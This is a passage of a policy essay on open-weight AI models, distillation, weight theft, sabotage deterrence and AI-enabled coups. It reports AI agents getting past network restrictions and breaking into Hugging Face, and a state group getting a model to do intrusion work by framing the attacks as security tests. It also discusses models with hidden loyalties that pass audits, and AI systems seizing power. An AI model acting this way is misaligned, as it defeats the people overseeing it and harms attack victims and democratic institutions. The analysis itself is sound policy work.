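| Set-up | Chips | Total memory | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, one byte per weight | 20 | 2.8 terabytes | Holding the weights (hypothetical) |
| H200, weights as released | 12 | 1.7 terabytes | Holding the weights |
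| H200, two machines | 16 | 2.3 terabytes | Running one copy |
| H100, an older chip | 32 | 2.6 terabytes | Running one copy |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 or more | Depends on the chip | Serving many users efficiently |

The two-machine set-up comes from vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), instructions for a widely used program that runs models. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) ran the model on 32 of the older chips the day after the release, and it was available eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rented out all 32 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a full year. A university, a ministry or a criminal gang could afford to rent them for at least a few weeks.

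Serving K3 to the public costs far more. The vLLM project recommends several machines for real traffic, even with NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips, and more machines are needed as the number of users grows. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025. In principle, that is enough to run roughly 150,000 copies of K3 at 32 chips each, while a ministry with the same weights and one rented set-up could run one. The ministry gains independence from its supplier, but it cannot train the next model, as Google can with its chips.

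### How far K3 trails closed models

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's ability to attack computers. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests.

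ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and gives credit for each stage the model reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for cyber work. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

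The testers also used the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best closed models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The network is an easy target because it has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

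The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on for ordinary customers, to measure the models' full capabilities. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, K3 would therefore compare better with the public version of a closed model than it did with the closed models in the tests.

In a second test, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short, bounded tasks, including forging certificates and turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can be good at linking known techniques and still fail to develop the hardest exploits.

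Measured by the date of the first complete attack on the simulated network, K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview. This measure understates the lag, because by the time K3 succeeded, the best closed models could complete the attack most of the time. The exact lag is less clear than the trend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that an analysis by the British institute found the gap between open and closed models in cyber ability had shrunk during the year.

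K3 looks even closer on general tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights, reports that K3 beats GPT-5.5 on nearly every test that has scores for both models. GPT-5.5 was available by May, so on these figures the general lag was at most about three months. K3 also beat Fable 5, released five weeks before K3, on some tests.

Part of the difference between the general and cyber results comes from safeguards. Moonshot compared K3 with the version of Fable 5 available to outsiders, which had its filters on. On one long programming test, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5's safeguards had diverted 35 per cent of the tasks to a weaker model. Moonshot acknowledged that this might have lowered Fable 5's score. In their cyber tests, the two governments used the closed models without such safeguards, so the gap they measured was bound to look larger.

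Many general tests are also too easy to separate the leading models. All six models in Moonshot's comparison scored between 91 and 94 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but on research-level physics problems K3 scored 23 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 32. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) finds K3 well behind in mathematics as well as cyber work, and suggests that both gaps could be a sign of distillation. Distillation could plausibly explain the cyber gap, because closed models refuse many requests for attack code, so a developer who trained on their answers would collect few good attacks. But Moonshot might also have trained its model less on hacking, and the test results can't show which explanation is right.

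### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, depends on asking the right questions. Good answers to programming problems, for instance, show how to divide a task into steps and recover from a mistake. A developer using distillation still needs a capable model to start with, but it avoids some of the cost of learning how to produce such answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) puts Moonshot's share at more than 3.4 million. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would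 total about seven billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training, but enough to matter in the later stages, which use much less data.

The White House made a more specific accusation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He said Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, which would add to the chip smuggling and foreign rental that American officials already complained about.

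Moonshot had given no public answer when these reports appeared. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded".

Fable 5 is very unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities. Because of the June shutdown, customers had used Fable for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched K3, and developers normally take months to train a model of that size. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, and older Claude models for longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February. The accusation may therefore be true without explaining much of K3's performance.

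The US government responded in July mainly with threats. The State Department had already told its diplomats in April to raise the issue with other governments. After K3's launch, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist for Moonshot. The company published the weights on schedule a few days later. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot's income, because its licence depends on contracts with foreign hosts, but they would come too late to keep K3 from anyone who had downloaded it.

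Selling a model's answers exposes its developer to copying, since any customer can keep them. Anthropic could have kept Fable's abilities to itself for longer by not releasing the model, but then it would have earned nothing from it. A developer can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities and limiting how much they can ask. In June, Anthropic tried quietly passing suspicious requests to a weaker model, which annoyed honest researchers, whose requests can look much like those of people trying to copy the model.

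### Theft of weights

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets all of its abilities and can run it without the filters the developer adds to its service. An intelligence service with a data centre would have no great difficulty supplying the chips.

Copying a file the size of K3 would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second. If a developer limited the data leaving its servers to ten megabits a second, the same copy would take two weeks. A developer can also give fewer staff access to the file and keep the weights encrypted except where the chips are using them. All of these measures make ordinary work harder, because researchers need the weights and the model cannot serve customers unless they are loaded on the chips. A commercial model has to run all day on thousands of machines, some of them in a cloud company's data centres.

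Outsiders can't tell how well any developer protects its model weights, since publishing the details would help an attacker. OpenAI took about two months to understand that its own AI agents were getting past network restrictions. That incident did not involve stolen weights, but a thief who went unnoticed for as long would have had ample time to copy a model. Companies that move this fast probably can't keep a determined intelligence service out indefinitely.

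### The case for publishing weights

More than 200 organisations defended open weights in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that published models let customers change suppliers, keep their data on their own machines and avoid frontier prices for simple tasks. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June shutdown is good evidence for that warning. The evidence on price is weaker so far, since most hosts initially charged as much for K3 as Moonshot did.

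The signatories have mixed interests. NVIDIA sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so all three gain when more companies run free models. Amazon had reported Fable 5's weaknesses to the treasury secretary six weeks earlier. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI did, although they keep their best models closed. The week before, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Krywko.

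The letter also asks lawmakers to distinguish distillation, which it calls a common and useful technique, from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. The distinction is reasonable, but the letter does not specify how many questions a customer may ask a closed model before distillation becomes unlawful extraction.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more political argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that this makes central control tempting, but he objects that such control lets a handful of companies decide who may do frontier research. He cites Anthropic's hidden downgrading of some requests, and thinks the company's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. He also thinks secrecy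 makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could look for errors and point them out.

Konwinski compares closed AI with the closed computer networks that telephone companies might have built if engineers had not kept the internet's basic rules open. The comparison works for research methods, which anyone can use once they know them. It works less well for models, which need replacing every few months at a cost of billions of dollars, unlike the internet's rules. Konwinski recognises this problem. He opposes unconditional openness and wants a well-funded public research effort, though he admits it would still have less money than the largest companies.

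Published weights also weaken a premise of Ben Thompson's argument about Anthropic, that a developer could gain power over the state by deciding how others use a vital technology. Once the Pentagon has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer withhold the model. This helps the Pentagon only if an open-weight model is good enough for the job. While the best models remain closed, their developers keep whatever bargaining power their lead over open-weight models gives them.

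### The case against

The letter accepts the main objection to its position, that a developer loses control of the weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic could respond to Amazon's report about Fable 5 by training a new filter and applying it to every user. If somebody finds a dangerous use for K3, Moonshot can improve its own service but cannot fix the copies on other people's machines. A user can also retrain a copy to refuse fewer requests.

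Closed models have also been misused, but their developers have a chance to notice. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign on its own service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips, no supplier would have been monitoring its use.

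Attempts are also cheap. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. An attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts would therefore spend about £650 per success against a similarly weak target. This is only a rough guide, because K3's price and the details of the two networks differ, but it shows why a low success rate offers little protection.

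Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Large companies with security staff can do this, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on organisations that run old systems with little money, which face better-equipped attackers and cannot make use of AI defences. A small hospital may gain less from downloading K3 than the criminals trying to extort it. However, the AI attacks seen so far were fairly easy to detect and mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. The main danger from K3 is probably more frequent attacks on places that were already badly protected.

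The harm a release does therefore depends partly on what defenders did beforehand. Glasswing's partners had about three months to look for flaws with Mythos Preview before an open-weight model could complete the same simulated attack. Repairs lagged behind discoveries, so a longer gap would have been useful. A permanent ban on publishing weights would go much further than is needed to give defenders that time, and would leave a few developers and governments to decide who gets protected.

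This reasoning holds for software because developers can fix it. It would not justify releasing a model that made biological weapons much easier to produce, since giving everyone the model would not make people immune to those weapons. The case for publishing K3 depends on what K3 can do, so each stronger model would need a separate case.

### Whether Beijing could stop the releases

The Chinese government cannot withdraw K3, but it could forbid Moonshot to publish the next model. The company's offices and staff are under its jurisdiction, and in 2026 Beijing kept advanced NVIDIA chips from companies that wanted them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states that treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind, for example after someone used one of those models to attack Chinese interests.

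For now Beijing has reasons to let the releases continue. In *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, the state newspaper Global Times contrasts Chinese openness, which it claims many countries welcome, with closed American models. Every foreign company that builds on K3 also becomes less dependent on American developers. While Chinese models are behind, publishing them gives American developers little they don't already have. But if a Chinese model took the lead, publishing it would give the advantage to American companies with many times more chips.

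Commercial pressure could end the releases sooner than a government order would. Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud. Moonshot may soon sell shares to the public, and K3's licence already asks hosts for an agreement that earlier Kimi licences did not require. A company with investors to satisfy and enough chips to serve its own customers would have less reason to give its best model away. States that depend on open weights would still have the models already published, but they would have to rent or train the next one.

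## Scenarios in which exclusive control becomes lasting power

On one British test in 2026, Anthropic's lead over its competitors lasted about a month. Some researchers argue that a lead not much longer than that could become permanent once AI is capable enough. In one scenario, a state or company uses its lead to dominate other states. In the other, someone uses AI to seize power in their own country. Both scenarios depend on AI systems that do not exist yet, but researchers can test parts of the arguments using arithmetic and historical evidence.

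### How a lead might grow

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the international version, in which the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Whether it does depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far behind the nearest competitor is. If the transition takes a week and the competitor is four months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins, but if it takes twenty years, several projects will go through it at roughly the same time.

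Four years of nuclear monopoly gave the United States no lasting advantage. Some argue that AI would be different because, unlike a bomb, it can already do some of the work of improving its own technology. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the first nation to have AI that automated AI research would gain an expanding lead. They call the extreme form, in which AI systems do all the research themselves, an intelligence recursion.

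In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. But they consider it less clear how much automated research would speed up AI progress.

AI may shorten only some of the work of research, which limits how much faster research can go. If it does half of a project instantly, the project still takes half as long as before, so research goes at most twice as fast. To make research three times faster, AI has to remove two thirds of the time. Large experiments occupy a cluster for weeks no matter who designed them, so a shortage of chips could keep the gain small even if AI wrote every line of code. Sam Altman has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or a month, which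 would be 10 or 120 times faster, but he is chief executive of OpenAI, which raises money on that possibility.

### Three times faster, four months behind

A made-up example shows how acceleration affects a lead. Two developers improve their models at the same speed, with one four months behind the other. Once a developer reaches a certain threshold, its AI does enough of the work to make its research three times faster. The table gives each developer's distance from the threshold in months of progress at the original speed.

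| Months after the leader reaches the threshold | Leader | Follower | Gap in progress | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 behind it | 4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 past it | 2 behind it | 8 | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 past it | 0 | 12 | 4 months |
| 8 | 24 past it | 12 past it | 12 | 4 months |

When the follower reaches the threshold, the leader is ahead by what used to be a year of progress, up from four months. But the follower now also works three times faster and covers that distance in four months, so it is still four months behind. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get a decisive lead, because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could carry one of them far ahead. Both are right in this example, because the gap in ability triples but the follower still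 arrives four months later.

The lead therefore lasts only if the leader does something irreversible within the four months or holds the follower back, most obviously by limiting its access to chips. If a shortage of chips means that the follower's research becomes only twice as fast at the threshold, it needs six months instead of four to cover the leader's first year of progress, and the lag goes on growing by a month every three months. Stealing the leader's weights or methods would shorten the lag.

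It is harder to say what a leader could finish in four months. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with the only superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) to develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that might even undo nuclear deterrence. But physical weapons have to be built as well as designed, and the Soviet bomb programme still needed factories after it had the plans. A missile shield over a continent would take years to build unless AI also transformed manufacturing. A short lead is most dangerous in areas that don't depend on factories. Cyberweapons, for example, are software, and a state could use them the day they were ready.

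A company with such a lead over other companies would also have to contend with its own government, which could take the model or order work to stop before the company had turned its research into weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would wait out those four months. Rival states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give one state a monopoly, and the threat would discourage such projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage to a data centre.

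A state practising MAIM would stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeded, whereas mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine MAIM is named after, deters an attack by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a saboteur need not be identifiable, because a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They think AI projects are easy targets because their data centres and chip supplies are exposed and security at most developers is lax.

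The sabotage would only have to stop the leader temporarily. In the example above, a four-month stoppage is enough for the follower to catch up. If the leader stops two months after crossing the threshold and resumes four months later, both developers will by then have made as much progress past the threshold as would have taken six months at the former pace.

A version of the idea has since entered the American debate about China. In his report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, considers what Washington should do if China gets artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at most mental work) first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former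 Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that Stokes also wants the United States to begin preparing drills.

It is doubtful that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives in and stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, and each small act of sabotage would warn it of worse to come. Their answer defends sabotage as a way to gain time, which is a weaker claim than that it would deter states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper fairly sympathetic to MAIM, also predicts that it would slow AI progress but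 not stop it permanently.

### Knowing when to act

A state can sabotage a rival's project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold thinks this is the plan's main weakness in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, leading the United States to attack needlessly. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made them far more useful. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for roughly that reason.

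Arnold adds that spying can itself provoke a crisis. An agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the agent intends to do. Each government would also have a reason to understate its own progress to avoid sabotage, so the other would learn to distrust reports that its rival was making little progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a policy of attacking only dangerous projects needs good information to work, whereas a race can continue without it. They propose inspection, including AI-assisted checks of data centres and ways to confirm where chips are. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risk, told Shapira in an interview that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not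 exist yet (*“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*).

Even with inspectors, the two sides would need a threshold. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion, when a large number of AI systems design the next generation without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. They also think a threshold can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has tested that threshold.

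The comparison with cyberattacks makes the proposal look more workable than it is, because a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while people outside a developer cannot see when its last human researcher stops making a difference. Automation is also arriving gradually. In the example above, research tripled in speed on a single day, but a real rival would see it become a little faster each month, with no obvious date on which to attack. A government could keep a few people signing off on the machines' work and deny that it had crossed any line.

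### Whether sabotage would stay limited

A short formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on game theory, helps to explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability p of destroying the enemy's weapons before he can use them. A failed strike costs the attacker D, and trying costs I in any case. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

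V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Let D be 100 and I be 1. The prize then has to be worth more than 102 if the strike has a 50% chance of working, and more than 910 if the chance is 10%. Submarines that can survive any attack push this chance, p, towards zero, so no realistic prize is large enough and both sides are safer waiting.

In the AI race that the paper describes, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the disaster too. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and each side has a strong reason to act early, by racing or by sabotage.

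Hendrycks and Khoja would object that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, but a saboteur still has to worry about it. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. A cyberattack that quietly ruins a training run might go unanswered, but a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would probably provoke a response.

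*Against racing to AGI* points out that sabotage becomes most dangerous if developers learn to resist cyberattacks, because a rival can then threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But much of the security that keeps out saboteurs also keeps out thieves. A developer that stayed vulnerable to Chinese intelligence would also be vulnerable to criminals who wanted the weights, and no government is likely to ask its own companies to take that risk.

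If sabotage brings the follower level with the leader, the follower may become the next threat, and the former leader then has the same reason to attack it. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the related formal objection that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed less aggressive plans. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose concentrating on surviving whatever the race produces, rather than trying to win or slow it. A resilient country has less to fear from a rival's four-month lead and so less reason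 to attack on a rumour. But resilience would offer little protection against an advantage as complete as the one Bostrom defined.

Governments that believed in such an advantage would probably attempt sabotage even if no one recommended it. Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that rivals should therefore discuss limits beforehand, but the evidence that those limits would hold is much weaker.

### What cheaper compute gives a follower

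A monopoly could also end without sabotage. If better algorithms keep halving the compute a capability needs every eight months, one that takes 100 times as much compute as a follower can obtain today will be within its reach in about four and a half years. Better chips will shorten the wait. On this view, followers eventually reach any given level of capability, and a lead only affects who gets there first.

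*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines when that conclusion holds. It compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget never grows, and assumes that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

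The gap between two models can look smaller or larger depending on the measure. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of many steps. The weaker model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong and the stronger model 0.1 per cent. Later, both make a tenth as many mistakes.

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, now | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
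| Longest task completed half the time, now | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task completed half the time, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

People who only want ten-step tasks done will soon stop caring which model they have, but for those who want the longest possible project done without help, the stronger model's advantage has grown tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an everyday example. The best programs are still improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is enough for most purposes.

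Some dangerous abilities have a fixed threshold. Once a model can guide a novice through making a particular weapon, a better model adds little, and cheaper models will gain the same ability. Other abilities depend on the opponent, such as breaking into a network that a newer model is defending. The leader may keep its advantage in these indefinitely, even if every follower passes the tests the leader passed last year.

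The advantage Bostrom describes is relative in this sense, because it means being able to defeat everyone else. But a follower does not have to equal the leader to avoid domination. The Soviet Union's first few atomic bombs endangered Western European capitals, although the United States had far more. If AI capability works the same way, a follower needs only enough of it to deter an attack, and that could be a fixed amount within its reach. But no fixed amount will be enough if AI lets the leader neutralise whatever the follower has.

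The theorem also applies only to the long run, not to the first four months. It assumes that algorithmic progress reaches everyone. Fogelson and colleagues accept that a developer might keep its best ideas secret, which would slow followers but not stop them as long as some progress remained public. Secrecy would matter most during a recursion, when the leader would own all the AI systems making the discoveries. By the same reasoning, in fields where performance has a ceiling, chip controls may only delay a rival.

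### Coups that need few people

Coups have often failed because people refused to cooperate. When Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders and workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991 elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies.

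The most straightforward way to turn exclusive control of AI into lasting power would be to replace the people who might refuse orders. If AI systems flew the drones, guarded the ministries and processed the taxes, whoever controlled their instructions could use them against the constitution without persuading any officers or clerks to cooperate. The state's monopoly of force, as Weber described it, has always depended on many people agreeing to carry out orders, but with an army of machines, one person could in practice hold that monopoly.

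An AI model could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI project might have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve him when it mattered. Armed forces could then buy and inspect the system and never discover this loyalty. If the model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

The remaining risk in the report is exclusive access. A small group with the only AI that was far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could use it to gain power step by step, some of it legally, until nobody could stop them. Developers already have a mild form of exclusive access, because their staff use new models before anyone else, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. If research sped up threefold and a company kept its new models to itself for four months, insiders' AI would be ahead of the public's by as much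 progress as used to take a year.

### Presidents and chief executives

This account applies to both heads of state and heads of AI companies, though their strengths differ. A president already commands the army and can order it to replace soldiers with machines. He can also cite national security to reserve the best models for a few officials. But he can't train a frontier model himself, so he depends on developers, whose staff might notice and object.

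A developer's chief executive has the model, the researchers and early access, but he has no soldiers, and the state has power over his staff and machines. He could overcome this weakness by selling the government military AI with hidden loyalties to the company, which would give the company control of the state's own weapons. It would not have to raise and pay an army, as the East India Company did.

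A president who wanted obedient AI and a chief executive who wanted protection from competitors or prosecutors might also work together, since each could give the other what they wanted. This seems more dangerous than either acting alone, because a state and its developers can otherwise check each other.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt safeguards before AI is capable enough to be used this way, though each safeguard has a gap.

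| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys a leader's illegal orders | Rules for official use of AI, and models that refuse to help with a coup | Somebody has to define an illegal order |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of models, and tight security around training | Passing an audit does not prove that a model is loyal to nobody |
| Access for a few insiders | Sharing the best models with several independent bodies | Wider access also helps criminals and spies |
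| One developer's AI runs the armed forces | Buying from several developers | A president would command all of their systems |

Refusal by the AI itself is the most important of these, because it would replace refusal by soldiers and officials. It could even be an improvement, since soldiers have often fired on crowds when ordered to. But Palmer Luckey's objection to letting a company limit what the army may do applies here too, and the AI might mistake an officer for a plotter and refuse his orders in a real emergency. A legislature, rather than a company, could decide which orders the models should refuse.

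American law currently makes this safeguard risky for a developer. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon might designate a developer a supply-chain risk for training its military models to refuse unconstitutional orders, unless Congress or the Pentagon had asked for such refusals. The officials most able to misuse such a model would have some influence over whether that request was made.

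Sharing access to AI models can protect against insiders without requiring anyone to publish the weights. A parliamentary committee or a court could use its own AI, as good as the president's, to examine what the government's systems were doing. This would help only if it could run the model on machines that the president could not switch off.

Armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them would take years of public budgets and contracts, so a sudden takeover by machines is unlikely in the near future. This obstacle applies less to the other routes, which need only computers and influence. Safeguards would be easiest to add while human soldiers still outnumber the machines, because a parliament can attach conditions to each purchase.

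Another objection is that the plotter might lose control of his own coup. A comment in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that he would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, with few people available to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

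Fear of a foreign lead could undermine the safeguards as well. A government that believed a rival was four months from dominating it would want a single project, strict secrecy and as few insiders as possible. Those are sensible precautions against foreign spies, but they would also leave fewer people able to notice a coup and refuse to take part.

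## Proposals for public control of frontier AI

Most safeguards against an AI-enabled coup depend on giving someone other than a president or chief executive some power over frontier models. Proposals range from ordinary company law to a state laboratory, and one would divide control among several countries.

### Private companies under general law

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that developers should stay private because nobody can tell in advance which technical ideas will work, and the way to find out is to let many firms try in a market. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support. Thierer would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. The Commerce Department's order on Fable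 5, four days later, was a good example of the political control he feared.

General law mostly makes a company pay for damage after it has happened. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but no company can pay out more than it is worth, so the deterrent is weakest for the largest disasters. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, another free-market group, also describes a gap in the law. An employer is liable when a worker harms someone in the course of business, but not when an AI agent does the same. Rules about faulty products would probably not have helped when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 either, because these were OpenAI's internal agents and had not been sold to customers. Congress could close this gap, and Thierer's approach would then cope with most break-ins.

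### Outside evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers and committed Anthropic to accepting them. That month, six companies, including Anthropic, promised to hire outside auditors in an accord with President Trump. Outside evaluators can examine a model before its release without the government having to learn how to run a laboratory.

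A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that deals with part of this problem. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report certain kinds of imminent danger within 72 hours. The framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

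The draft makes it hard for the government to act on such a report. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No incident that the leading developers have disclosed did that much harm, so the department would have to argue about what might have happened.

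Anthropic has an interest in a law that would have stopped officials from shutting down its models by letter. But the Cato Institute also wants a judge to decide, because a president could otherwise use a safety power to silence a company whose models produce answers he dislikes. Courts can hear urgent cases quickly, so involving a judge need not cause a dangerous delay.

### Licences

Under mandatory licensing, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government has to show that it is dangerous. The best argument for licensing is that officials can refuse a licence before the model is released, which matters because nobody can recall published weights.

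American drug regulation works in a similar way and has drawn complaints for decades. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recalls the claim that stricter review after 1962 caused a "drug lag" that kept new treatments from patients. Slow AI licensing could also keep a good tool for finding software flaws from the people who fix those flaws.

A more serious objection is that an official who can grant a licence can also withhold one from a critic. The danger is greater if the rules are secret. A company cannot easily plan for a rule it has not read, or challenge it in court. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials and the largest AI companies met at the White House that August to try to settle how the government would regulate frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the rules stayed private.

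### Public shares

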